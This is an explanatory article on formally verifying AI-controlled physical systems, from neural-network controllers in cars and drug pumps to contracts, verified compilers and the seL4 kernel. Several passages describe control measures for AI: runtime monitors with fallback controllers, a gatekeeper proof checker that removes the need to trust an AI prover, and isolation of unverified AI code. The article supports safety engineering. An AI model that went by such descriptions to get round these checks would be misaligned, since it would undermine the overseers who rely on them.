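# Using formally verified software in safety proofs for AI-controlled physical systems

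## What a safety proof for an AI-controlled machine must cover

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software senses and acts on a physical process. Examples include cars, drones, drug pumps and aircraft autopilots. In each, sensors measure the machine and its surroundings, software decides what to do, and brakes, motors or valves carry out the decision. The physical process, which engineers call the plant, responds. That response changes what the sensors measure next, and the loop repeats.

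Neural networks make some of the decisions in a growing number of these machines. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) mention CERN's cooling towers and advisory systems for pilots. They explain that networks are attractive because they can learn complicated control strategies and still be light enough to run in real time. But training, not a programmer, sets the numbers inside a network. Nobody can tell what the network will do by reading those numbers, so it is hard to prove anything about a machine that depends on them.

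Here, "prove" refers to formal verification, which means showing, with a machine-checked or automated argument, that a system meets its specification. A specification is a mathematical statement of what a component or system must do or must never do. For example, "the car stays less than 3 metres from the centre line" can be a specification, but "the car drives safely" can't be one until someone defines "safely" in numbers. A verified component is software with a proof that it meets its specification whenever its stated assumptions hold. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training, usually a neural network.

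Proofs can come from automated solvers or from interactive theorem provers such as Isabelle, Rocq and Lean, in which people or AI systems build proofs that a small core checks. Either way, the proof relies on unproved assumptions, such as that the checking core is correct, that the equations describe the plant accurately, and that the specification is the right one. The trusted base is everything that nobody has proved but that must be correct for the proof to apply to the real machine.

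### A car in a crosswind

Daggitt and colleagues write the whole machine as W(S(N)), where N is the neural network, S is the conventional software around it, and W is a model of the world in which the machine operates. The nesting follows the control loop, in which the software calls the network and the world responds to the software. Safety is a property of all three together.

Daggitt and colleagues take their running example from a 1990 exercise by Robert Boyer, Milton Green and J Strother Moore. A car travels along a straight road while a crosswind pushes it sideways. At each time step, the controller receives the current and previous readings of the car's position and adjusts its sideways velocity. The 1990 controller was an ordinary program. Boyer, Green and Moore proved that the car never leaves the road if the wind shifts by no more than 1 per unit of time and the sensor is never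 off by more than 0.25. Daggitt and colleagues replace this program with a neural network and ask what conditions the network must satisfy for the theorem to still hold.

A single inequality turns out to be enough. The ideal correction in this model is the previous reading minus twice the current one, and the network's output has to stay within 1.25 of that ideal for all readings up to 3.25 on either side of the centre line. To see why, work through the equations of motion. Nearly everything cancels, including the speed of the wind, and what is left is a sum of errors:

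next position = wind shift − 2 × (current sensor error) + (previous sensor error) + (network's deviation from the ideal)

The wind contributes at most 1, the two sensor errors together at most 0.75, and the network less than 1.25, so the car stays less than 3 units from the centre. At that distance its sensor readings are below 3.25, so the inequality also covers the network's next decision, and the same sum applies. Being less than 3 units from the centre is therefore an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves.

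If S is verified, someone has proved that it reads the sensor on time, passes the right two numbers to the network and applies the network's answer exactly. But if a gust shifts the wind by 2 instead of 1, the sum can come close to 4, and the car can leave the road even though all the code is correct. A dirty sensor that is off by 1 is worse, because the current error counts double. If the network's answer misses the ideal by more than 3, the car leaves the road on a calm day with a perfect sensor, even though S meets its specification. A proof about the code covers S, but a proof that the car stays on the road also requires true statements about W and N, and a rule for combining the results.

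In the crosswind case, the network N can be verified directly. An automated solver checks the inequality for every permitted pair of readings, whereas a test would check only a sample. This method suits small networks with short specifications. For example, the network in Daggitt and colleagues' second case study, a controller that chooses drug doses, has five inputs, hidden layers of 128 and 64 nodes, and one output.

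Engineers can also leave the network unverified and add a monitor and a fallback controller. The monitor is code that checks, while the system runs, whether an action or observation fits the verified model. The fallback controller is a simple verified controller that takes over when the monitor rejects an action. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a version in which the system checks, before each action, that the fallback controller would very likely still be able to bring the machine back to a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or runs out of time, the fallback controller takes over, and it can be expected to recover because the previous step's check passed. This approach does not limit the network's size or opacity, but a cautious monitor will sometimes overrule a good decision.

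Neither approach works for some learned components, so the proof has to rely on an assumption about them. For example, nobody has a mathematical definition of which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, so a solver has no specification to check. The crosswind theorem already assumes that the position reading is "never off by more than 0.25". If that reading comes from a camera and an image-recognition network, this is an assumption about a learned component, and the theorem applies only if that bound holds. A real vehicle is likely to need all three approaches, each for different components.

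### How long the guarantee lasts

Many automated tools use reachability analysis. They start with the set of states in which the system might begin, compute the set it could occupy after each step, and check that no set contains an unsafe state. The resulting guarantee covers only the steps computed. These tools can analyse the network and the plant together, but they slow down quickly as systems grow and the number of steps increases. According to Daggitt and colleagues, they rarely get beyond a few hundred steps. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 300 steps in half a minute, which may be long enough for a parking manoeuvre but not for a pump that a patient wears for a year.

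An infinite-horizon guarantee is a proof that the system stays safe for as long as it runs. The usual way to get one is to find an invariant, a condition that every step preserves, so that the proof covers any number of steps. In the drug-dosing study, a neural network sets each dose based on the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white-cell count, age and weight. Daggitt and colleagues proved that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the patient receives. Their proof is about 1,200 lines of Rocq and uses induction on the number of doses. They believe it is the first such result in a general-purpose theorem prover for a neural network controlling a system that changes continuously.

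The world model in that proof treats the body as a single volume of blood, and the proof requires doses to be far enough apart for each one to pass its peak. Rocq accepts the solver's result about the network without checking it, so the trusted base includes both the solver and the software that connects it to Rocq.

A proof that a machine is safe "as long as it runs" holds only as long as the model of the world stays true. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple formula for the effect of model error. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof of safety over n steps justifies a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the machine will be safe in the real world. If ε is one in a million and there are ten steps a second, this lower bound falls to about 37 per cent after 28 hours. The figure is pessimistic because it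 counts every model error as an accident, but it shows that an "infinite" safety guarantee means little without a good world model.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a position paper by seventeen authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It groups several existing research agendas under one name and argues that AI systems in safety-critical settings should have quantitative guarantees, just as aircraft and nuclear plants must already meet strict standards.

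Dalrymple and colleagues start from the weakness of testing. They reason that if an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. Even that is generous, because a car that averages exactly one failure per million miles has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through any given million without one. The larger problem is that the inference holds only while the roads stay as they were during the test. Human drivers, once used to autonomous cars, may drive more aggressively around them, and the test results would then no longer reflect actual road conditions.

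Their alternative has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings and how uncertain those effects are. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Relative to the world model, a verifier either proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it fails to. In the crosswind example, the world model is the equations of motion and the limits on wind and sensor error, the specification is "never leaves the road", and the verifier is the solver and theorem prover together.

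A safety proof needs a world model because harm happens in the physical world. Without one, a specification can only relate a network's inputs to its outputs. Such a specification can cover some useful properties, such as giving the same answer when an image changes slightly, but, as Dalrymple observes, "not any physical kind of safety".

The paper grades the world model, the specification and the verifier by how much safety each would bring if it worked. At level 0, the world model's assumptions are implicit in the training data. Higher levels include learned black-box simulators, then causal models that human experts have fully audited, and then models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical law (level 4). Level 5 uses no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Specifications range from none to a complete encoding of everything humans might want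 (level 7), with hand-written rules for limited properties at level 3. Verifiers range from no guarantee (level 0) and ad hoc testing (level 1) to a proof short enough for a person to read and check (level 10). Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong.

On these scales, the crosswind proof has a level 3 specification and a level 9 verifier. Its world model is harder to rate. Dalrymple and colleagues expect hand-built models to reach level 4 or 5, but that seems too high for a model of a car in which the wind changes only once per tick.

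The design sketched for a full autonomous vehicle has more layers. The specification is a "rulebook", a set of driving rules ranked by priority, and the world model is a collection of traffic scenarios that includes other road users and the weather. Onboard monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over, which has a smaller specification to meet and relies on weaker assumptions about its surroundings. It remains in dispute whether anyone can write an adequate model of a busy street.

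### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

When the paper appeared, its first author, David Dalrymple, was already directing a programme based on the same idea at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) put the budget at £59 million over four years.

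The original aim was a "gatekeeper". The most capable AI systems of the day would help human experts write a mathematical model of, for example, an electricity grid, and a specification for its controller. People would audit every change. AI systems would also train the controller and search for a proof that it met the specification. The controller would be deployed only if a simple, formally verified proof checker accepted the proof. Nobody would have to trust the AI that found the proof, since the checker would reject a faulty one. Dalrymple's thesis gives a sample specification, which requires the controller to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been unharmed had it done nothing.

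There was also a political hope that rival developers would agree to use frontier AI only under such guarantees. They might find this in their interest if AI used this way could protect society against rogue systems within fifteen years and, in the meantime, yield more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI.

ARIA had set aside £18 million for a single non-profit organisation to do the machine learning, but cancelled that part of the programme in November 2025, before choosing one. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he would more likely than not have selected no team. Every frontier model of the previous twelve months had exceeded his expectations, and he now thought that many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without its funding.

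ARIA then dropped a planned funding round for cyber-physical systems and turned to cybersecurity applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the round was meant to demonstrate a safer way of deploying powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service, but was dropped because it relied on the hypothesis that high-risk models might stay out of open circulation, which had proved false. Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme since before its launch, became director, and Dalrymple moved to an advisory post.

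In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis, dated May 2026, Ammann confirms the new course. The £18 million funds an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce formally verified software, models and proofs. Ammann thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme aims to make society more resilient instead. Cybersecurity comes first, partly because HACMS, an American defence project, had already shown that verified software could withstand sustained attack on real vehicles. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

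The thesis still covers physical machines such as cars and drug pumps, but as a later stage, in which engineers certify a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller as one system. Current funding is for verified components, the S in W(S(N)). Ammann also expects that as AI takes over the proving, the trusted base will consist mostly of the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully.

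In early December 2026, ARIA was using its *Safeguarded AI* funding page to invite teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week sprints. A separate partner would attack each finished system. ARIA had not yet announced the winners of the previous round.

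## How guarantees about parts combine into a guarantee about the whole

A verified component meets its specification only while its assumptions hold, so a proof about a whole machine has to show that they hold once the component is in place. Engineers keep track of this with contracts, which state what each component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, credit the method to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli, who set it out in 1985.

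The position sensor in the crosswind car might have the contract "If the lens is clean, each reading is within 0.25 of the car's true position." The proof that the car stays on the road assumes readings at least that accurate. The sensor's guarantee implies this assumption, or "discharges" it in logicians' terms. A sensor accurate to 0.1 would also discharge it, but one accurate to 0.3 would not. No other part of the car guarantees that the lens is clean, so this becomes an assumption of the car as a whole, and someone has to keep the lens clean for the proof to apply.

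Joining parts therefore takes two checks. First, the parts' guarantees, together with the whole machine's assumptions, must imply every part's assumptions. Second, the parts' guarantees must imply the guarantee the engineers want for the whole machine. Both checks use only the contracts, so nobody has to read one part's code to verify another.

To verify a single part, Capucci and Myers treat it as a machine with an internal state. The state determines the output, and each input moves the machine to a new state. Someone chooses a safety condition on the state and proves two implications:

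- If the state is safe and the input satisfies the assumption, the next state is safe.
- If the state is safe, the output satisfies the guarantee.

The safety condition is then an invariant for as long as the inputs satisfy the assumption.

Contracts also determine when one part can replace another. The new part must assume no more than the old one and guarantee no less. Engineers then say that it refines the old part. A sensor accurate to 0.1 that also works with a dirty lens can replace the original, and the proof about the car still holds. A sensor accurate to 0.01 that works only in daylight can't replace it, because the old contract did not assume daylight. The same idea connects a simple model to a detailed one. Capucci and Myers prove that if every step of a detailed system matches a step of a simpler one, the simpler system's contract, suitably translated, also holds for the detailed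 system.

### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the loss to the unit that measured the rocket's attitude and motion. The unit had worked well on Ariane 4, and its software was practically unchanged. One routine converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4, so the number grew too large to convert. The unit reported an error and shut itself down, as its specification required. The backup unit ran the same software and had already stopped for the same reason. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

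Engineers had looked for this kind of error. They found seven variables that could overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that caused the failure, partly to keep the processor's load below 80 per cent and partly because they reasoned that the values were physically limited or had a large margin. In contract terms, the component assumed that the value would stay in range, which was true for Ariane 4's trajectory but not for Ariane 5's.

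Nobody noticed the problem because the assumption was not written where a reviewer would find it. The unit's specification gave no operating limits, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements. A formal proof that the conversion never overflows would have made the assumption explicit, since the proof requires an upper bound on the number. To prevent the failure, someone would still have had to compare that bound with the new trajectory. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that declaring operating limits should be mandatory for every mission-critical device.

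### Circular assumptions

Suppose two cars are driving side by side, and each has the contract "if the other car stays in its lane, I stay in mine". If both swerve at the same moment, neither has broken its contract. "A implies B" and "B implies A" are both true when A and B are both false, so the two contracts together don't prove that either car stays in its lane. This matters for control software because a control loop is circular by design. The controller works properly only if the plant is in a reasonable state, which in turn depends on the controller working properly.

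We can avoid this problem by adding time to each contract, which becomes "if the other car has stayed in its lane until now, I will stay in mine for the next second". By induction over time, if both cars start in their lanes, both are still there after one second, then after two, and so on. The induction needs a starting moment at which both guarantees hold, and a delay, so that each guarantee depends only on what has already happened. Capucci and Myers build this delay into their definition of a part, in which an input can change the next state but the current output depends only on the current state.

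### A rule for machines with a neural network

Daggitt and colleagues have a rule for proving that W(S(N)), a network N inside its software S and world model W, is safe. It has two premises:

ψ(N)

for every f, ψ(f) implies Φ(W(S(f)))

Φ ("phi") is the safety property of the whole machine, such as "the car never leaves the road". ψ ("psi") is the network's specification, which describes only how its outputs must relate to its inputs. The letter f stands for any function with the same kinds of input and output as the network, so the "for every f" statement applies to the network N. Together with ψ(N), it implies Φ(W(S(N))), the theorem the engineers want.

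An automated solver for neural networks proves the premise ψ(N), and people prove the other premise, the "for every f" statement or system theorem, in an interactive theorem prover. The proof of the system theorem doesn't refer to the network's weights or layers, because it assumes only that f satisfies ψ. The theorem would apply equally well to a lookup table or a one-line formula that satisfies ψ.

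Because of this separation, a larger network makes ψ(N) harder to check but leaves the system theorem unchanged. If engineers retrain the network, they need to recheck only ψ(N). *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) describes software that enforces this recheck. It stores a digital fingerprint of the network file alongside the solver's result, and if anyone changes the file afterwards, the combined proof fails in the theorem prover Agda.

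Putting the network itself into a theorem prover would be much harder. PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, has about 3,500 operators, but Daggitt and colleagues report that earlier attempts to represent trained networks in provers supported only three. They have proved the crosswind theorem in four provers (Agda, Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra), each time treating the network as a function assumed only to satisfy ψ.

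The hard part is then choosing ψ. If it is too weak, the system theorem is false, and if it is too strong, training may never produce a network that satisfies it. Finding a good ψ mostly takes knowledge of the machine rather than of machine learning.

ψ must also mean the same thing in both proofs, which is less trivial than it sounds. The car's network does not take positions in metres. The software first rescales readings from the range −4 to 4 to the range 0 to 1, so a limit of ±3.25 metres becomes 0.09375 and 0.90625. If one person writes ψ in metres for the theorem prover and another rewrites it in rescaled numbers for the solver, a slip leaves two correct proofs that do not fit together. Daggitt and colleagues call this problem the embedding gap. With their Vehicle language, engineers write ψ once, in metres, and the software generates the version for each tool.

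Writing a contract for a learned component does not guarantee that the component meets it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends contracts for all such components, but as a record of the conditions a component should work in and how it should behave, not as guarantees. In the rule above, ψ becomes a guarantee only when the solver has proved ψ(N).

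### The crosswind car in full

The road is 6 units wide, so the car has to stay within 3 units of the centre line. At each step, p is its position, v its own sideways velocity, w the wind speed and s the sensor's reading. A prime marks the value one step later:

w′ = w + wind shift, where the shift is at most 1 in either direction

p′ = p + v + w′

s′ = p′ + e′, where the sensor error e′ is at most 0.25 in either direction

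v′ = v + N(s′, s)

The network's only inputs are the two latest readings, s′ and s. Its specification ψ is |N(s′, s) + 2s′ − s| < 1.25 for readings within ±3.25.

The network can correct the car's position without being given the wind speed. Rearranging the position equation gives v + w′ = p′ − p, so the distance the car has just moved equals its velocity plus the wind. If the velocity and wind stayed the same, the car would move that distance again and end up at 2p′ − p. To bring it to the centre line instead, the network should add p − 2p′ to the velocity. It has only the readings s and s′, not the true positions, so the best it can do is add s − 2s′.

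To find the next position, p″, write d for the next wind shift and substitute:

p″ = p′ + v′ + w″

p″ = p′ + v + N(s′, s) + w′ + d

p″ = 2p′ − p + N(s′, s) + d

p″ = [N(s′, s) + 2s′ − s] − 2e′ + e + d

The third line uses v + w′ = p′ − p. The last line replaces each position with the reading minus its error, which gives the familiar sum of errors, less than 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 3. This bound holds in strong wind as well as light wind, provided that the wind changes gradually.

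The bracket is guaranteed to be below 1.25 only while the car is on the road, so using this bound to prove that the car stays on the road would be circular without induction. Suppose the car starts on the centre line with no wind and no sideways velocity. The first step moves it by at most 1 unit, so its first two positions are both within 3 units of the centre. Whenever two consecutive positions are within 3 units of the centre, ψ applies and the next position is too. By induction, the car never leaves the road.

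The induction has to cover two consecutive positions, because a car that is 2.9 units from the centre and moving outwards at 5 units per step is still on the road but will soon leave it. Another way to rule out this case is to require that p + v + w, the car's next position if the wind stays the same, is less than 2 units from the centre. A wind shift of 1 then can't push the car off the road.

The conventional controller from 1990 satisfies almost the same condition. A tutorial by Imandra, the company behind the prover of the same name, uses whole numbers for all quantities. Its proof lists 13 "good" combinations of position and total sideways velocity, and in each, position plus velocity is between −2 and 2. The prover shows that every possible wind shift leads from a good combination to another good one, then extends this by induction to wind histories of any length. With a deliberately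 faulty controller, the proof fails, and the prover produces a counterexample in which the wind strengthens three times in a row.

The old controller also returns the car to the centre line once the wind has stayed constant for four steps, and keeps it there until the wind changes. ψ does not imply this, so a network that satisfies ψ could leave the car up to 2 units off centre even in a steady wind. Guaranteeing the stronger behaviour would require a different ψ and a new proof.

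### Doubling the sensor error

Now suppose that the sensor can be off by 0.5. The network is the same and still satisfies ψ, but the errors add up differently:

| Source of error | Sensor error up to 0.25 | Sensor error up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Network's deviation from s − 2s′ | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Twice the current sensor error | 0.5 | 1 |
| Previous sensor error | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Wind shift | 1 | 1 |
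| Limit on distance from the centre | 3 | 3.75 |

The proof fails in two places. The sum is no longer enough to prove that the car stays within 3 units. A car near the edge of the road can also now produce a reading of 3.5, which is outside the range that ψ covers, so ψ does not limit the network's output.

The car can quickly leave the road. For example, ψ allows a network that always overshoots the ideal correction by 1.2. If the car is on the centre line but the sensor reads −0.5 after a previous reading of 0, the ideal correction is 1, so this network adds 2.2 to the velocity. If the wind then shifts by 1 in the same direction, the car ends up 3.2 units from the centre.

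A better network can repair the proof. If the sensor error is at most E, the network's deviation must be less than 2 − 3E for all readings up to 3 + E. If E is 0.5, for example, the deviation must be less than 0.5 for readings up to 3.5. If E is two thirds, the deviation would have to be less than zero, so no network can satisfy the specification. The engineers would then need a better sensor, a wider road or a different kind of controller.

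Daggitt and colleagues call the car example a toy scenario. A real car also has to reach its destination and avoid obstacles, and its dynamics are far more complicated.

### Cruise control and lane keeping

Adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assist, which many cars already have, show how contracts work at a more realistic scale. The cruise control sets the acceleration and keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, while the lane-keeping assist sets the steering. Neither is safe in isolation, because no steering system can keep a car in its lane on a sharp bend if the car is going too fast, and a cruise control can't choose a safe speed without some limit on how sharply the car will turn.

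Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, separate the two with contracts. Their framework, CoCoSaFe, lets cruise control assume that the curvature of the car's path stays within fixed limits, which lane keeping guarantees. Lane keeping assumes that the speed stays within fixed limits, which cruise control guarantees. A further condition connects speed v to curvature κ:

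v ≤ √(gμ/κ)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road. A car on a bend needs a sideways acceleration of v²κ, and the tyres can supply at most gμ. On a bend with a radius of 167 metres, the maximum speed is about 130 kilometres per hour when μ is 0.8, which is typical of dry asphalt, and about 46 on ice, with a μ of 0.1. The original list of requirements did not include this condition, and Nenchev and colleagues added it when they began to write the contracts.

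These assumptions also look circular, but Nenchev and colleagues avoid the problem by checking each controller against a range of conditions fixed in advance. Lane keeping has to be safe at every permitted speed, whatever the cruise control is doing, and cruise control has to be safe for every permitted curvature. This makes the proof conservative, because it also has to cover combinations that may never occur. To limit this, they divide the ranges into segments and assume only the sharpest bend or highest speed within each segment.

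For each system, Nenchev and colleagues then compute a set of safe states, from each of which at least one permitted action leads to another safe state. They verify that the controller's code always picks such an action, which requires looking only one step ahead, however long the drive. They did this for seven types of controller, both conventional ones and neural networks, and the checks took minutes on an ordinary workstation. But the proof assumes perfect perception, so it doesn't cover errors such as a camera misjudging the position of the lane. It also takes the friction coefficient as given.

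### Composing Lyapunov functions

The contracts so far have been about staying within limits. Engineers often also want to prove that a machine returns to normal after a disturbance, and the standard tool for this is a Lyapunov function. It assigns a number to each state, much like the energy of a pendulum with friction. The number is zero only when the system is at rest in the desired state, and it falls whenever nothing disturbs the system. Engineers can check this from the differential equations without solving them.

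When there are disturbances, the number must grow no faster than the strength of the disturbance minus a "leak" that increases with the number. A limited disturbance can then push the system only a limited distance from rest, and the system settles once the disturbance stops. This works as a contract, with an assumption about the size of the input and a guarantee about the size of the output.

Suppose that system A feeds its output into system B. Let a and b be the values of their Lyapunov functions, u the size of the outside disturbance, and c the strength of A's effect on B:

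rate of change of a ≤ u − a

rate of change of b ≤ ca − b

rate of change of (a + b) ≤ u − (1 − c)a − b

If c is less than 1, the sum a + b is a Lyapunov function for the combined system. Each connection uses up an allowance, which Capucci and Myers call the connection's "slack". Slacks add up as engineers join more systems, and the proof of stability works only if some of the leak is left over after all the systems are joined.

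If c is 1 or more, the sum fails, but a weighted sum that gives a more weight still works, because A affects B but B doesn't affect A. If B also feeds back into A with strength d, a suitable weighting exists only when c times d is less than 1. Above that, each system can amplify the other until both grow out of control, even though either would settle on its own. A proof that the whole is stable therefore has to account for how strongly the parts interact.

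Capucci and Myers show that these numerical contracts combine by essentially the same rules as yes-or-no contracts, and that both kinds carry over from a simple model to a more detailed one. They develop the algebra and leave practical tools to later work. ARIA funded both authors.

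## How software is proved correct and what the proof says

Contracts let engineers combine the parts of a machine, but someone still has to show that the code in each part fulfils its contract. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) lists tests, proofs and runtime checks as ways to do this. Runtime checks catch an error only when it happens, which in a car may be at full speed.

### A speed limiter

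Suppose a neural network in a car requests changes of speed, and a short routine applies them while keeping the speed setting between 0 and 3,000 centimetres per second (108 kilometres per hour). If v is the current setting and r the requested change, the routine is:

s = v + r

if s > 3000, return 3000

if s < 0, return 0

otherwise, return s

Engineers call such a routine "saturating" because its output stops at a limit. Its contract consists of a precondition, which must be true when the routine starts, and a postcondition, which the routine guarantees when it finishes. The postcondition is that the result equals v + r, limited to the range 0 to 3,000. The precondition includes 0 ≤ v ≤ 3,000, but that condition alone isn't enough.

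The numbers here are 16-bit integers, like the one that overflowed on Ariane 5, so they run from −32,768 to 32,767. On many processors, a sum that is too large wraps round to the negative end of the range. If v is 3,000 and r is 30,000, the true sum is 33,000, but the processor computes −32,536 and the routine returns 0, which orders the car to stop even though the network's output was a request for more speed.

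A verification tool finds this problem by turning the code and its contract into proof obligations, which are logical formulas that together imply the postcondition. This routine has four:

- The sum v + r stays between −32,768 and 32,767.
- If s is above 3,000, then 3,000 is the correct result.
- If s is below 0, then 0 is the correct result.
- If s is between 0 and 3,000, then s is the correct result.

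The tool passes each formula to an automated solver, usually an SMT solver, which reasons about logic combined with integers, arrays and similar structures. The solver looks for values that make the formula false. If it can show there are none, it has proved the formula. The solver would find a counterexample to the first obligation, such as v = 3000 and r = 30000. The proof succeeds once the precondition also requires r ≤ 29767, because v + r is then at most 32,767 even at top speed. Negative requests need no extra limit, since v is never below 0.

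The theorem now holds, but only if something guarantees that the network never asks for more than 29,767. A better solution is to rewrite the routine so that it never computes a sum that might overflow:

if r > 3000 − v, return 3000

if r < −v, return 0

otherwise, return v + r

This version adds v and r only after establishing that their sum is between 0 and 3,000, so the theorem holds for every 16-bit r, whatever the network does. The remaining precondition is that v is in range. Since v is the routine's own previous output, it is in range at every step if it is in range at the first. This follows by the same kind of induction used to prove that the crosswind car stays on the road.

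A computer could also test this routine on all 197 million permitted pairs of v and r. That stops being possible as soon as the routine has to handle, say, a list of ten planned speeds, which can take about 10⁴⁸ different values. To limit every speed in a list of length n, the program uses a loop:

i = 0

while i < n, limit the speed at position i, then add 1 to i

The value of n isn't fixed in advance, so the tool can't just follow the loop to its end. Instead, the programmer supplies a loop invariant, such as "i is between 0 and n, and every speed before position i is between 0 and 3,000". The solver then has to show that the invariant is true before the loop starts and that each pass preserves it. The first part is easy because there are no speeds before position 0. When the loop stops, i equals n, so the invariant covers the whole list. The solver also has to show that the loop stops,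 which follows because n − i shrinks by 1 on each pass and can't go below 0. It must also show that i is a valid position whenever the program uses it, because otherwise the loop would overwrite memory used for something else.

This invariant still allows a loop that replaces every speed with zero. To rule that out, the programmer also has to state that each speed before position i is the limited version of the original speed, and that the speeds from i onwards are unchanged. Writing such annotations takes training in logic that most developers lack, which Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes as a barrier to wider use.

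### What the tools prove and what they trust

Dafny, Verus, SPARK and Frama-C all work roughly as above. The programmer writes contracts and invariants next to the code, and solvers prove most of the obligations. If a solver runs out of time on a true formula, which can happen, the programmer adds intermediate steps as hints.

An interactive theorem prover, which checks proofs with a small core called a kernel, usually takes far more work than a solver, but it suits properties that solvers can't handle. Some tools combine the approaches. For example, Aeneas translates Rust programs into Lean, whose kernel then checks the proofs. According to Lean (2026), generating proof obligations inside an interactive theorem prover had not scaled to large programs by June 2026.

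| Tool | What engineers can prove | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Isabelle, Rocq, Lean | Any property they can state mathematically, about a model of the code | The kernel and the model of the programming language or processor |
| Dafny | Programs in Dafny's own language meet their contracts and terminate | Dafny, its solver and the compiler |
| Verus | Rust programs meet their contracts | Verus, its solver and the Rust compiler |
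| SPARK | Programs in a subset of Ada have no runtime errors, such as overflow, and meet their contracts | SPARK's tools, their solvers and the Ada compiler |
| Frama-C | The same, for annotated C programs | Frama-C's analysers, their solvers and the C compiler |
| CompCert | The assembly code it produces behaves as the C source requires | Rocq's kernel, the models of C and assembly, and the assembler |
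| CakeML | The machine code it produces behaves as the source requires, for a dialect of the language ML | The kernel of the prover HOL4 and the model of the processor |

CompCert and CakeML are verified compilers, programs proved to translate source code correctly into instructions for a processor. An error in a compiler can introduce a bug into code that someone has proved correct, so using a verified compiler removes a large component from the trusted base, the parts of a system that are assumed to be correct. A verified compiler also preserves mistakes in the source code, and would faithfully translate a speed limiter that enforces the wrong speed. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that CompCert and its proof came to 42,000 lines and took three person-years. The code CompCert produced ran 12 per cent slower than code from the standard compiler, GCC, at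 a common optimisation setting. Researchers have used CakeML to compile the verified part of a robot's controller.

Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why CompCert took much less effort than the seL4 kernel. CompCert's specification is short, since the compiled program only has to behave like the source program. CompCert also works in more than ten independent passes, which its team could prove correct separately.

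### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the part of an operating system that has to run with full control over the computer. It divides up memory and processor time and passes messages between programs. It also keeps track of capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each give a program a particular right, such as writing to one block of memory. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) puts it at about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

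Its main theorem is functional correctness, which means that the C code does only what the specification allows. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, 2026) explains that the proof connects an abstract specification to a more detailed executable one, and the executable specification to the C code. Each layer refines the one above. If the proof's assumptions hold, the code therefore cannot overflow a buffer or crash from an invalid pointer.

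Many smaller theorems support the main one. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives an example about dangling pointers, which refer to objects that no longer exist. If the kernel has none before it swaps two valid capabilities, it has none afterwards. The absence of dangling pointers is an invariant, like the car's distance from the centre line.

Functional correctness would be little use if the specification let any program read or change another's memory, so the seL4 team also proved that the kernel enforces access control. A program can change only what its capabilities allow. They proved a form of non-interference as well. In a suitable configuration, nothing that happens in one partition of the computer affects what another partition can observe, except through channels the designers have opened. A further proof showed that the compiled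 binary preserves the meaning of the C code, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted.

The theorems still assume that the processor works as modelled and that the hand-written assembly and start-up code are correct. Devices that can write directly to memory need separate restrictions, and software in one partition may still infer something about another from how long operations take. Someone must also assign the capabilities correctly.

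These isolation theorems let unverified AI software share a computer with verified code. The proof about the speed limiter assumes that nothing else changes v, or the limit of 3,000, while the routine is running. On an ordinary operating system, a bug in a camera driver could overwrite either. On seL4, the camera software and the neural network can run in a partition with no capability to write to the limiter's memory, and the access-control theorem then proves the assumption. Nobody has to verify the network's code, because the network can influence the limiter only through the request r, and the limiter's theorem covers every r.

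Isolation does not make the network's request sensible. The network can still request 108 kilometres per hour in front of a wall, and the limiter will allow it. The limiter must also run in time for the next decision, and whether it does depends on how the kernel schedules the partitions.

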